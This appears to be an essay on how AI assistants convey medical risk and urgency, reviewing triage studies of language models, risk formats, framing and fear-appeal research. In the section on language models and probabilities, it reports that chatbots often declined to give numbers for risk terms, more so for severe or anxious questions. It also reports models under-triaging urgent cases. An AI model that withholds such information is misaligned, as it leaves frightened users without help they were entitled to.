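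In Mount Sinai's announcement, one of the researchers says the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were erratic. Users who had a method in mind got the banner in 16 of 96 responses, and those with active suicidal thoughts but no method got it in 23 of 96. Each of those totals comes entirely from one scenario, so a different scenario could have reversed the order.

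When the banner was missing, the written answers still told the man with a method in mind to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the study's doctors considered acceptable. But a person in crisis may need to talk to someone that night, and a banner that depends on whether they mention a blood test can't be relied on to connect them.

Other assistants have similar gaps. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a blinded comparison from September 2026, judged the crisis response complete in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese assistant. ChatGPT advised less urgent care than needed in 10% of all its 90 answers, Gemini in 16% and Doubao in 22%.

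### Help from written protocols

One possible remedy is to have the model follow a written protocol. Janiszewski and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5.2 works through telephone nurses' guidelines. It chose the right level in 95% of its 566 test cases, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 alone. Most of the gain came from having the right guideline. Accuracy was 90% when the researchers pasted the guideline's text into the prompt and let the model decide, but only 50% when they let the model search the web instead.

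The system did much worse on cases that weren't written around its guidelines, scoring 41% on one outside set and 58% on another. In the first set, more than half of its errors were failures to reach any recommendation, because the descriptions left out details needed to apply the guidelines. A nurse would have asked for those details, and the researchers are working on a version that can do the same.

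Rules can also make a model worse. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 emergency-department cases. One was a language model with a prompt, and the other added a set of rules. The tool with rules under-triaged 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the plain tool, and over-triaged only slightly fewer cases. Among patients in the most urgent category, the plain tool ranked 67% too low, nearly always by one level. The tool with rules ranked 85% too low and put 45% of these patients at least two levels too low.

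In a separate test of 40 cases, the tool with rules gave each case the same urgency level in all 20 runs, while the plain tool's levels varied. A developer who tested only for consistency would therefore have chosen the tool with rules, the more dangerous version. Similarly, Harada found that settings that made gpt-4o-mini's answers more repeatable left its urgent cases just as badly under-triaged.

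Models that output a probability for each level might be easier to combine with an action threshold. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 of them. The best got 72.1% of invented cases right, so Bontrup advises against replacing existing triage software with them. But with an error margin of 5%, the best model could decide early for about half of users whether they had an emergency, and the rest would answer more questions.

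### Newer models and simple instructions

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published triage tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The most recent models in the studies above are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in *CARE-Bench*. Their successors are probably better at medicine, but they may not have improved as much at choosing a level. In *CARE-Bench*, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher than the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 when both had the short instruction, though the difference may be due to chance.

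Better instructions may help as much as a better model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level for 90% of the vignettes and GPT-5.4 for 88%, the two highest scores in the paper. Each figure comes from a single run, so the true gain could be smaller. More reasoning may not always help. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87% without extended thinking and 82% with it, mainly because it over-triaged more of the cases that described only symptoms.

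## Stating the size of a risk in numbers and words

Once an assistant has decided how urgent its advice should be, stating the size of the risk seems the fairest way to press someone to act. If the flyer hears that about one sore calf in sixty is due to a clot, they can weigh that against a lost afternoon for themselves. In many studies of a similar approach, researchers told people their own chance of getting a disease, and mostly their habits didn't change, or not for long.

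### What people do when they learn their own risk

*Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) summarises nine systematic reviews covering 36 separate studies. Some participants received a calculated risk score, a genetic result, a scan of their arteries or a test of their lungs or breath, while a comparison group received no personal risk information. None of the reviews found strong or consistent effects on smoking, diet, exercise or drinking.

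Numerical risk scores were among the least promising methods. More vivid feedback did somewhat better. In one review, smokers who learned their "lung age" (the age of a healthy person whose lungs work about as well as theirs) were roughly twice as likely to quit. In another, showing people medical scans raised the odds of quitting by a factor of 2.8 across three trials. But in a third review, seven studies of artery scans produced only one significant result.

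*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) covers only genetic risk and includes 18 trials. The table shows its main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 1 or a difference of 0 means no effect.

| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect of learning one's genetic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
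| Quitting smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations (−0.13 to 0.08) |
| Drinking less alcohol | 3 | 239 | 0.07 standard deviations (−0.20 to 0.35) |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.20 to 0.11) |

If 10 in 100 smokers would quit anyway, an odds ratio of 0.92 means that about 9 in 100 quit after hearing their genetic risk. The data are also compatible with as few as 6 or 7 quitting, or as many as 13. The effect on diet, if it is real, would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, and nearly all the evidence for it is self-reported.

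Five of the trials also measured motivation or intention to change, and none found an effect. This may be because many people already wanted to change. French and colleagues argue that people more often fail to change their habits because they lack the means to manage their own behaviour than because they don't want to change. Only 3 of their 36 studies tried to strengthen people's belief that they could change.

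Neither review measured knowledge. Some of the smokers may have understood their risk and decided to keep smoking, in which case the information could still have been useful if the aim was to let them choose. Most of the trials were also weak. Hollands and colleagues judged only 4 of the 18 to be at low risk of bias.

A risk figure may be better at prompting a single action, such as the flyer's trip to a clinic, than a lasting change, such as a new diet. Hollands and colleagues note that in earlier, non-randomised studies, people who learned they carried a cancer-related gene had more screening and preventive surgery. But the one large, well-conducted trial of this kind, on bowel cancer screening, found no effect on attendance. So an assistant that wants the flyer to go today should say so, and not rely on "one in sixty" to convey the urgency.

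### A doubling, or two more cases

Numbers matter more when people compare options, and their format then has a large influence. Suppose a medicine raises the yearly risk of a blood clot from 2 to 4 in 10,000. An assistant could truthfully say that the medicine doubles the risk (a relative risk) or that it causes 2 more cases per 10,000 people who take it for a year (an absolute difference). The next table compares this medicine with one that doubles a much larger risk.

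| Description | From 2 to 4 in 10,000 | From 2 to 4 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | Doubles | Doubles |
| Extra cases per 10,000 people | 2 | 200 |
| People taking it for each extra case | 5,000 | 50 |
| Chance of having no clot | Falls from 99.98% to 99.96% | Falls from 98% to 96% |

If clots are the only side effect considered, refusing the first medicine makes sense when a clot is more than 5,000 times as bad as going without the medicine, and refusing the second makes sense when it is more than 50 times as bad. A user who is told only "It doubles your risk" can't tell these situations apart, and an assistant can't compare a relative risk with an action threshold either.

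In October 1995, British drug regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues explain in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007) that the risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 extra abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Pregnancy raises the risk of a clot by more than the newer pills did. This wasn't an experiment, and the warning might have caused alarm even if it had included the absolute figures.

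Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* covers 35 studies of patients and health professionals. People thought a treatment's benefit was larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and found it more persuasive (by 0.66) when it was described as a relative rather than an absolute risk reduction, but they understood it no better. Professionals and patients responded similarly. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a later review of 101 studies by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), reached the same conclusion about perceptions and intentions.

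*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of patients said they would choose a medicine when they saw its benefit in relative terms, against 15% when they saw it in absolute terms. The choice was hypothetical, and nobody knows how much of that gap would remain when patients make real choices. None of the 83 comparisons in the Cochrane review measured behaviour.

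Farmer and colleagues also ran an experiment on a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers read that eating mushrooms more than twice a week lowered the risk by 50%. Others read that about 9 in 100 frequent mushroom eaters had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 people who seldom ate them. The researchers then asked 1,093 readers about the numbers.

Readers of the relative version had to guess the absolute risks, and their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were accurate. But individual guesses missed the higher figure by 16 points on average, compared with under 6 for readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to remember them. Readers rated the absolute version no harder to follow and no less interesting, so an assistant probably loses little by using it. The readers were volunteers, and four in five had a degree, so others might find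 the numbers harder.

Relative risks are useful because they can apply to people with different starting risks. The same medicine may roughly double the risk of a clot for a healthy 25-year-old and for a 70-year-old who has already had one, although the 70-year-old's starting risk is far higher. An assistant that gave both users the figure "2 more cases in 10,000" would greatly understate the increase for the older one. It should calculate the absolute change from the user's own starting risk where it can, and mention the doubling only alongside that starting risk.

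### Counting people

The 9 in 108 chance of a clot for the train passenger with a swollen calf came from counting people in a group of a thousand. In percentages, the same calculation is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%.

Many people who see such a problem in percentages guess close to 90%. Natural frequencies are counts that follow one group of people through each step. In the Cochrane review, people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations, but all of that evidence was about diagnostic and screening tests.

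For a single risk, "10 in 100" is not always better than "10%". In an experiment reported in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects were more likely when they saw frequencies rather than percentages, in three of four cases. They also put their own risk above the stated figure, partly because the answer scale accepted only whole percentages, although two of the drugs had risks of 0.1% and 0.01%.

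Risks are easier to understand when they are stated with small denominators. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* found that about 61% of the Australian cancer patients studied understood "3 out of every 10 people", but only 36% understood "50 out of 1000 people". Still, 32% misread "1 in 5 people", and almost a quarter of that group thought it meant 5%.

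Two risks are easier for the user to compare when they have the same denominator. In "1 in 5,000 against 1 in 2,500", the bigger risk has the smaller number, so "2 in 10,000 against 4 in 10,000" is safer. The "1 in X" form may also be more persuasive. Pighin (2023) discusses an experiment with real donations in which a campaign that used this form attracted more donors, and larger gifts, than one that gave the same information with a fixed denominator. But the donors saw the two campaigns side by side, which may have produced the effect.

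The user also needs to know whose risk the number describes, and over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, recommends wording such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". A statement like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out both the group and the period.

### What "likely" means

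People interpret words for risk very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The Australian cancer patients also varied widely in how they interpreted such words.

Official definitions of risk words conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any chance up to 10%. For drug labels, the European Commission recommends a scale on which "rare" means up to 1 person in 1,000, "uncommon" up to 1 in 100 and "common" up to 1 in 10, according to Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026). A 1 in 60 chance of a clot is therefore "very unlikely" on the climate scale and "common" on the drug scale. An assistant could cite an authority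 for either word, but the two words would leave users with opposite impressions.

An assistant should put a number beside the word, the format the cancer patients most often preferred. It will often lack a reliable number, as it does for the sore calf, but it can still give a rough range and say that it is imprecise. "Probably a few in a hundred at most, though I can't work it out precisely" tells the user more than "unlikely" does.

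### Lives saved and lives lost

Framing means describing the same facts in different terms. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

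A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and another with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. These are the same two programmes, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die. Yet 78% of this group took the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to a tendency to avoid gambles when thinking about gains and accept them when thinking about losses.

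The effect is real but probably smaller than it first appeared. Many Labs, a 2014 project that repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants, found an effect roughly half the original size.

Framing in health messages is different. These messages usually recommend one action and describe either the benefit of taking it ("if you get the leg checked, a doctor can treat a clot early") or the possible harm from not taking it ("if you don't, a clot could reach your lungs"). The user isn't choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result, so the disease problem is a poor guide to how well either message will work.

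Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen compared messages about gains with messages about losses in two meta-analyses. In 93 studies on preventing disease (2007), messages about gains were slightly more persuasive (a correlation of 0.03), and the advantage seemed to come from messages about dental hygiene. In 53 studies on detecting disease (2009), messages about losses were slightly more persuasive (a correlation of 0.04), which seemed to come from messages about breast cancer.

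Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff (2012) analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately in 94 studies. Gain messages changed preventive behaviour more than loss messages did, mostly for skin protection, quitting smoking and exercise. The correlation was 0.08, so if half of all readers acted overall, about 54% would act on the gain version and 46% on the loss version. Gallagher and Updegraff found no significant difference for attitudes or intentions, or for detecting disease.

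Even the result for exercise is shaky. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a meta-analysis of trials in inactive adults, found no significant difference between gain and loss messages in their effect on intentions (eight studies, 937 people) or behaviour (eight studies, 1,110 people). In general populations, gain messages changed behaviour more, by 0.39 standard deviations, but this was one positive result among several subgroup comparisons and could easily be luck.

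Having a calf examined for a clot is a form of detection. On the most favourable reading of this evidence, the loss message would therefore have a tiny advantage, but that advantage was found in studies of breast cancer. This is a weak reason for an assistant to open with the risk of a fatal embolism, even setting aside whether it is manipulative to choose a frame to steer someone.

### Whether any description is neutral

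An assistant can't avoid framing a risk. It has to say that 4 people in 10,000 will have a clot, say that 9,996 won't, or give both facts in some order. Using absolute numbers doesn't remove the effect of framing. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read that it affects 3 more people in 100, on top of the usual 10, than when they read "13 in 100 versus 10 in 100", even though both versions are absolute, complete and correct.

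Charts have the same problem. The difference between two risks looks larger when a chart shows only the people who are harmed than when it also shows everyone who stays well. Benda and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong.

A description of a risk is fairer when it gives both the chance of harm and the chance of no harm, as in "About 1 in 60 people in your position has a clot, and the other 59 don't." An assistant should also state benefits and harms in the same format, over the same period and with the same denominator. If it says a drug "halves your risk of a fracture" but causes stomach trouble in "only 2 people in 100", it makes the benefit look big and the harm look small without stating anything false.

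Another approach is to judge a format by how well it helps people make choices that match what they care about. For example, someone who dreads a stroke more than they dislike daily medication would take tablets to prevent one. The Cochrane reviewers were uncertain whether relative risks help people choose in line with their values. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, 2009) tested several formats on decisions about statins, which lower cholesterol, and suggest that natural frequencies are probably the most suitable.

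If a decision is so close that the user would accept an operation with "90% survival" but refuse one with "10% mortality", they don't yet have a settled preference, and picking one description would amount to making the choice for them. Under this standard, the assistant should give both and ask what worries them most. The flyer's decision is less sensitive to wording, so a long discussion of framing would delay the trip without helping them decide.

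### How language models describe probabilities

Chatbots also misinterpret words for risk, and may have added to the confusion over them. Researchers at Vanderbilt used 800 patient-style prompts to ask ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what terms such as "rare" and "common" meant. On average, the models set the upper limit for "rare" at 4% of people, for "uncommon" at 12% and for "common" at 36%. The figure for "rare" is forty times the limit on European drug labels.

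The models often declined to give a number, in some instances more than 90% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*. Vanderbilt Health reports that they declined more often when the medical problem was severe or the question sounded anxious. This is nearly the opposite of what users need, since a frightened person with a serious symptom has the most to gain from learning how likely the danger is. All four models are now old, and newer ones may give numbers more often.

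*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested the opposite skill, turning known probabilities into words. The researchers generated 100 imaginary forecasts, with likelihoods from 5% to 95% and varying amounts of evidence behind them. For each forecast, a model saw a list of 100 estimates and chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also chose one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was. The researchers tested nine models, asking every question ten times at each of ten settings for output randomness.

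Consistency is the share of repeated answers that agreed with each other. The calibration score starts with pairs of forecasts to which the model gave different phrases, and counts how often the stronger phrase went with the higher number (ties count half). The researchers then reduced the score for models that never used some of the phrases:

calibration = share of pairs in the right order × log(phrases used) / log(7).

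A perfect score is 1. The results were as follows.

| Model | Calibration: how likely | Calibration: how certain | Consistency: how likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
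| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Most models were fairly consistent, but a model can be consistent by giving the same vague answer to everything. DeepSeek R1 7B was almost perfectly consistent and had the worst calibration for likelihood. The formula also gives much lower scores to models that use few distinct phrases. A model that used only two phrases, always in the right order, would score 0.36, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model confused high risks with low ones.

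A separate check avoided that problem by comparing the models' phrases with the probability ranges that experts attach to them. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the others were off by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate how likely things were, though GPT-5.4 barely did.

Every model did badly at describing certainty. They nearly always chose a middling phrase such as "somewhat certain", whether the forecast rested on much evidence or little. Their low scores were partly due to the scoring method, which used the amount of evidence behind each forecast. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, which is still not good. Stating the summary figures outright didn't help any model, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words rather than reading the data.

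The forecasts came in six settings. Three had high stakes (a catastrophic flood, cancer and a severe allergic reaction to a drug), one had medium stakes (gambling), and two had low stakes (restaurant tips and sightings of the northern lights). The setting changed the calibration of most models, though it barely affected GPT-5.4. Higher stakes didn't consistently raise or lower the scores, but six settings are too few to rule out a pattern.

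An assistant should aim to describe a 5% chance in the same words whether it concerns seeing the northern lights or having an allergic reaction. The difference in stakes belongs in the step it recommends and the deadline it gives. If the assistant called a 5% chance of cancer "likely" because cancer is terrible, a user who then considered how terrible cancer is would count the severity twice.

The experiment's lowest likelihood was 5%, so it did not test the smaller risks that matter most for questions like the flyer's. Words may be too coarse for those risks. If a missed clot is as bad as 50 wasted afternoons, the train passenger with an 8.3% chance of a clot should see a doctor, and one with a 1% chance should rest at home. On the climate panel's scale, an assistant could correctly tell both of them that a clot is "very unlikely".

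## When alarm moves people to act

A reader who understands that a clot is unlikely but dangerous may still do nothing about it. Some people who learn of a danger call a doctor, while others find a reason to stop thinking about it. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1950s, mostly by testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to move people to a recommended action, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. An answer that opens with a clot reaching the lungs is close to a fear appeal, even if nobody designed it to frighten.

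Health organisations disagree about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Researchers disagree too, but both camps give much the same advice, which is to pair a warning with something the reader can do about it.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

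The reasoning behind that advice comes mostly from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains that, under this model, people who receive a warning make two judgements, one after the other.

Suppose the passenger reads that a sore calf could be a clot. They first judge the threat, which depends on how likely they think they are to have a clot (susceptibility) and how bad they think it would be (severity). If the threat seems small, they lose interest and do nothing. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action, seeing a doctor, would help (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy).

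A flyer who answers yes to both questions deals with the danger by booking an appointment, which Witte called danger control. A flyer who answers no to either one is still frightened but sees no way to remove the danger, so they try to reduce their fear instead, which is called fear control. They might decide that they are too young for a clot or that the assistant always exaggerates, or they might just close the app. Similarly, a driver who reads about texting at the wheel might decide that they, at least, can text safely.

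Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described similar reactions in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists them as inattention, aggression towards the person giving the warning, and avoidance, which includes forgetting the message or playing down the threat. An assistant would have trouble spotting most of these, because a user who stops replying may have stopped listening or may have gone to call a doctor.

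In the weaker version of the model, a threat moves people less when they doubt that they can do anything about it. In the stronger version, a warning makes people who feel helpless less likely to act than if they had never read it. Much of the dispute is about whether the stronger version is true.

### The meta-analyses

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong appeals combined with strong efficacy messages changed behaviour most, while strong appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive reactions. Efficacy messages saying that the recommended action works were associated with a 0.26 standard deviation increase in the recommended behaviour, and those saying that the reader can take the action were associated with a 0.25 increase.

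Those results have some weaknesses. Witte and Allen accepted studies that compared only two strengths of message, and a message one team called "strong" might have been "moderate" to another. In their final analysis, they counted a message as high in efficacy if it had either kind of efficacy information, so they couldn't tell which kind mattered.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) set a much stricter test. It counted only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently, with a group for each combination of high and low. The studies also had to measure behavior, not just attitudes or intentions.

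In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations, and stronger efficacy information changed behaviour only when the threat was high, by 0.71 standard deviations. When efficacy was low, a stronger threat seemed to make people less likely to act, although *Reactions to threatening health messages*, a 2012 paper by some of the same researchers, describes that effect as only "almost significant". Peters and colleagues advise using threats only where pilot studies show that the message also raises efficacy.

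Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, included far more studies. Each had to be an experiment that gave one group a frightening message and another a milder message, a neutral one or none, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They found 127 papers that qualified, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35.

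An effect of 0.29 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The figures below express this effect as a number of people who act. They come from reversing the formula that Tannenbaum and colleagues used for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Type of message | Average effect | People who act, if 10 in 100 would anyway | People who act, if 50 in 100 would anyway |
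|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 16 | 63 |
| With efficacy information | 0.43 | 19 | 69 |
| Without efficacy information | 0.21 | 14 | 59 |

A typical fear appeal might persuade 6 to 13 more people in every 100. This probably overestimates the effect on behaviour, because the average also includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change.

Messages also had a larger average effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they recommended a habit that people had to keep up (0.21). Going to a clinic about a sore calf is a one-time action. The comparison is between studies, though, so the messages about one-time actions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

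In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did not seem to work better than moderately frightening ones (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). So an assistant that has already said a clot can reach the lungs has little reason to describe what happens next.

### Saying that the action works

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to find out which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. They included studies that measured intentions or behaviour and described their messages well enough for coders to identify the efficacy information in each. This gave them 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Most of the studies also appear in the 2015 meta-analysis, and Albarracín worked on both, so the similar average effect here (0.31) does not independently confirm the earlier result.

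| Efficacy information in the fear appeal | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The reader is able to take it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Messages had about twice the effect when they included a statement that the action works. A statement that people could take the action made no detectable difference, with or without the first statement.

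This seems to contradict Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), who concluded in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* that self-efficacy matters most. But the evidence on self-efficacy is thin. Only one of the 84 papers Bigsby and Albarracín included, a 1987 experiment on exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, varied the two kinds of information independently. According to the effect sizes Tannenbaum and colleagues list for it, the threat raised intentions by 1.42 standard deviations when the message had no efficacy information and lowered them by 0.11 when it said only that the reader could manage the exercise. Each comparison had 40 people, and no theory predicts that pattern, so chance probably explains much of it.

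Telling people that they can do something also may not make them believe it. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis of attempts to change how people see a risk. Those that succeeded in raising only the belief that the action works had an effect of 0.38, and those that also raised people's confidence in themselves had an effect of 0.98. There were only seven or eight studies of each kind. Still, a phone number and opening hours might convince people that they can act, whereas the sentence "you can do this" may not.

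The most useful result for a developer may come from a smaller analysis of 19 comparisons in which everyone got a frightening message and only the efficacy information differed. Better efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals themselves. Some of that gap is artificial, because in several of the experiments the other group was told that the action was hard or didn't work well, which is worse than being told nothing.

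In one such experiment, some readers learned that condoms make it possible to prevent HIV infection, and others that infection is possible even with a condom. Both statements are true. With 30 people per comparison, the threat raised intentions by 0.76 in the first group and lowered them by 0.19 in the second. An honest assistant will often have to mention that a treatment or precaution can fail. It should immediately add how well the measure usually works, or the reader may conclude there is no point in taking it.

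### Why the reviews disagree

Critics and defenders of fear appeals have mostly looked at the same experiments. The invented figures below show how they could reach different conclusions.

| Percentage who see a doctor | After a mild message | After a frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who think they can get help | 40 | 54 |
| Readers who think they can't | 30 | 26 |

If the two kinds of reader are equally common, the frightening message raises the overall share who see a doctor from 35% to 40%. A reviewer who compares only the two messages will conclude that fear works, while one who separates the readers will find that it helps one kind and harms the other. Both would be right. A health department might care most about the overall figure, but an assistant needs to know which kind of reader it has.

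Critics argue that most fear-appeal studies can't show this pattern because they never varied efficacy. Peters and colleagues excluded nearly all of them for that reason. That left six studies, which are too few to establish whether alarm harms helpless readers, or by how much.

Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted the messages by whether they contained efficacy information, and even those without it had a positive average effect of 0.21. Fear appeals did not reliably make things worse in any category they examined. But people who receive a message without efficacy information may already know what to do. As Witte and Allen pointed out, such readers fall back on their past experience. More than half of the samples were university students, many of whom presumably had a health centre nearby. The result suggests that leaving the information out usually doesn't backfire, but it provides much less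 evidence about people who feel unable to act.

Two experiments in the same collection suggest that the difficulty of the action matters. Without efficacy information, a frightening message had almost no effect on smokers' intentions to quit (−0.01), but with it the effect was large (0.81), in comparisons of nearly 280 people each. For tetanus vaccination, the frightening message worked about equally well without efficacy information (0.59) and with it (0.52), though these comparisons had fewer than 50 people each. Most people already believe they can get an injection, whereas many smokers have tried to quit and failed.

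The argument resumed in 2018. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) summarizes the critics as claiming that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. This is a decent argument against frightening pictures on cigarette packets. It applies less to the flyer, who needs to make one phone call, but a user with a gambling habit or unpayable debts is much more like the smoker.

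Critics also complain that many studies measure what people intend to do rather than what they do. This is a serious problem, since fewer than half of the patients in the Portuguese study followed their own stated plan. But Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed behaviour separately. Messages that stressed both the severity of a threat and the reader's own susceptibility changed behaviour, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.63. Messages that stressed severity alone may have had no effect on behaviour, since their interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42.

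Averages can also hide bad failures. Effects in individual samples ranged from −1.57 to 3.01, and the lowest came from a 1966 study of 52 smokers. The more frightening message made them much less likely to follow a recommendation to have a one-time check, even though it included efficacy information. An assistant would be asking the flyer to do something uncomfortably similar. This sample is cited because it had the worst result of the 248, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

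More recent research has done little to settle whether alarm moves people to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 papers, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than one without the fear appeal.

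In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article about the virus had no stronger intentions to follow the rules than people who read a milder one. But the more threatening article raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment was a weak test. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* also found no clear benefit from repeated messages during the pandemic. Its authors suggest that participants may already have felt so threatened that a slight change in that feeling made no difference.

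A developer can have an assistant include efficacy information with alarming advice before the dispute is settled. The information prevents harm if fear backfires without it, and makes the answer more effective if fear merely works less well without it. It takes the user a few seconds to read.

### Someone who asked

Campaigns have to get the attention of people who are thinking about something else, and fear is good for that. Someone who asks an assistant about a sore calf is already paying attention and is probably a little worried. The assistant may still have to mention the danger, since a user who suspects a strain may never have considered a blood clot, but one clear sentence will often be enough.

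Some users are already more afraid than they need to be. Someone who has just spent an hour reading about embolisms needs to know what to do now and how likely it is to help, and doesn't need to be told that clots can be fatal. For this person, the assistant could say almost nothing about the danger and still recommend the same step by the same deadline.

An assistant can also ask what is stopping someone, whereas the designers of a poster campaign have to guess whether their audience doubts the treatment, can't afford it or has no way to get to it. The assistant can then deal with the actual obstacle. If the user has no car, it can look for a clinic on a bus route. If they expect the receptionist to brush them off, it can suggest what to say. Removing obstacles may be why buttons worked so much better than warnings in the simulated banking app. A button makes the safe action easier, so it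 may raise self-efficacy more than any encouraging sentence could.

The research doesn't carry over perfectly to AI assistants. The average participant was about 23 years old, and most read a prepared message about a topic the researchers had chosen. Few were ill or in pain. The studies also usually compared a frightening message with a mild one or none, whereas an assistant will answer the question anyway and has to choose between several ways of doing so. And a campaign can count as a success if it moves most of its audience and puts off a few, but a good average doesn't help the user who is put off.

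### Three answers about a sore calf

The differences are easier to see in complete answers. Suppose the flyer lives in Britain and has no chest pain or breathlessness. An answer with the threat alone might read:

> Pain in one calf after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot. Part of the clot can break off and travel to the lungs, which can be fatal.

Even when a warning is accurate, the fear it causes doesn't determine what people do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who point out that knowing someone is afraid isn't enough to predict whether they will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run. An air passenger frightened by a health warning will probably ring the surgery if they have a helpful doctor, but one who has never managed to get an appointment might search online until they find reassurance.

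An answer with the action alone might read:

> Ask your GP surgery for an urgent appointment today. If they can't see you, call 111.

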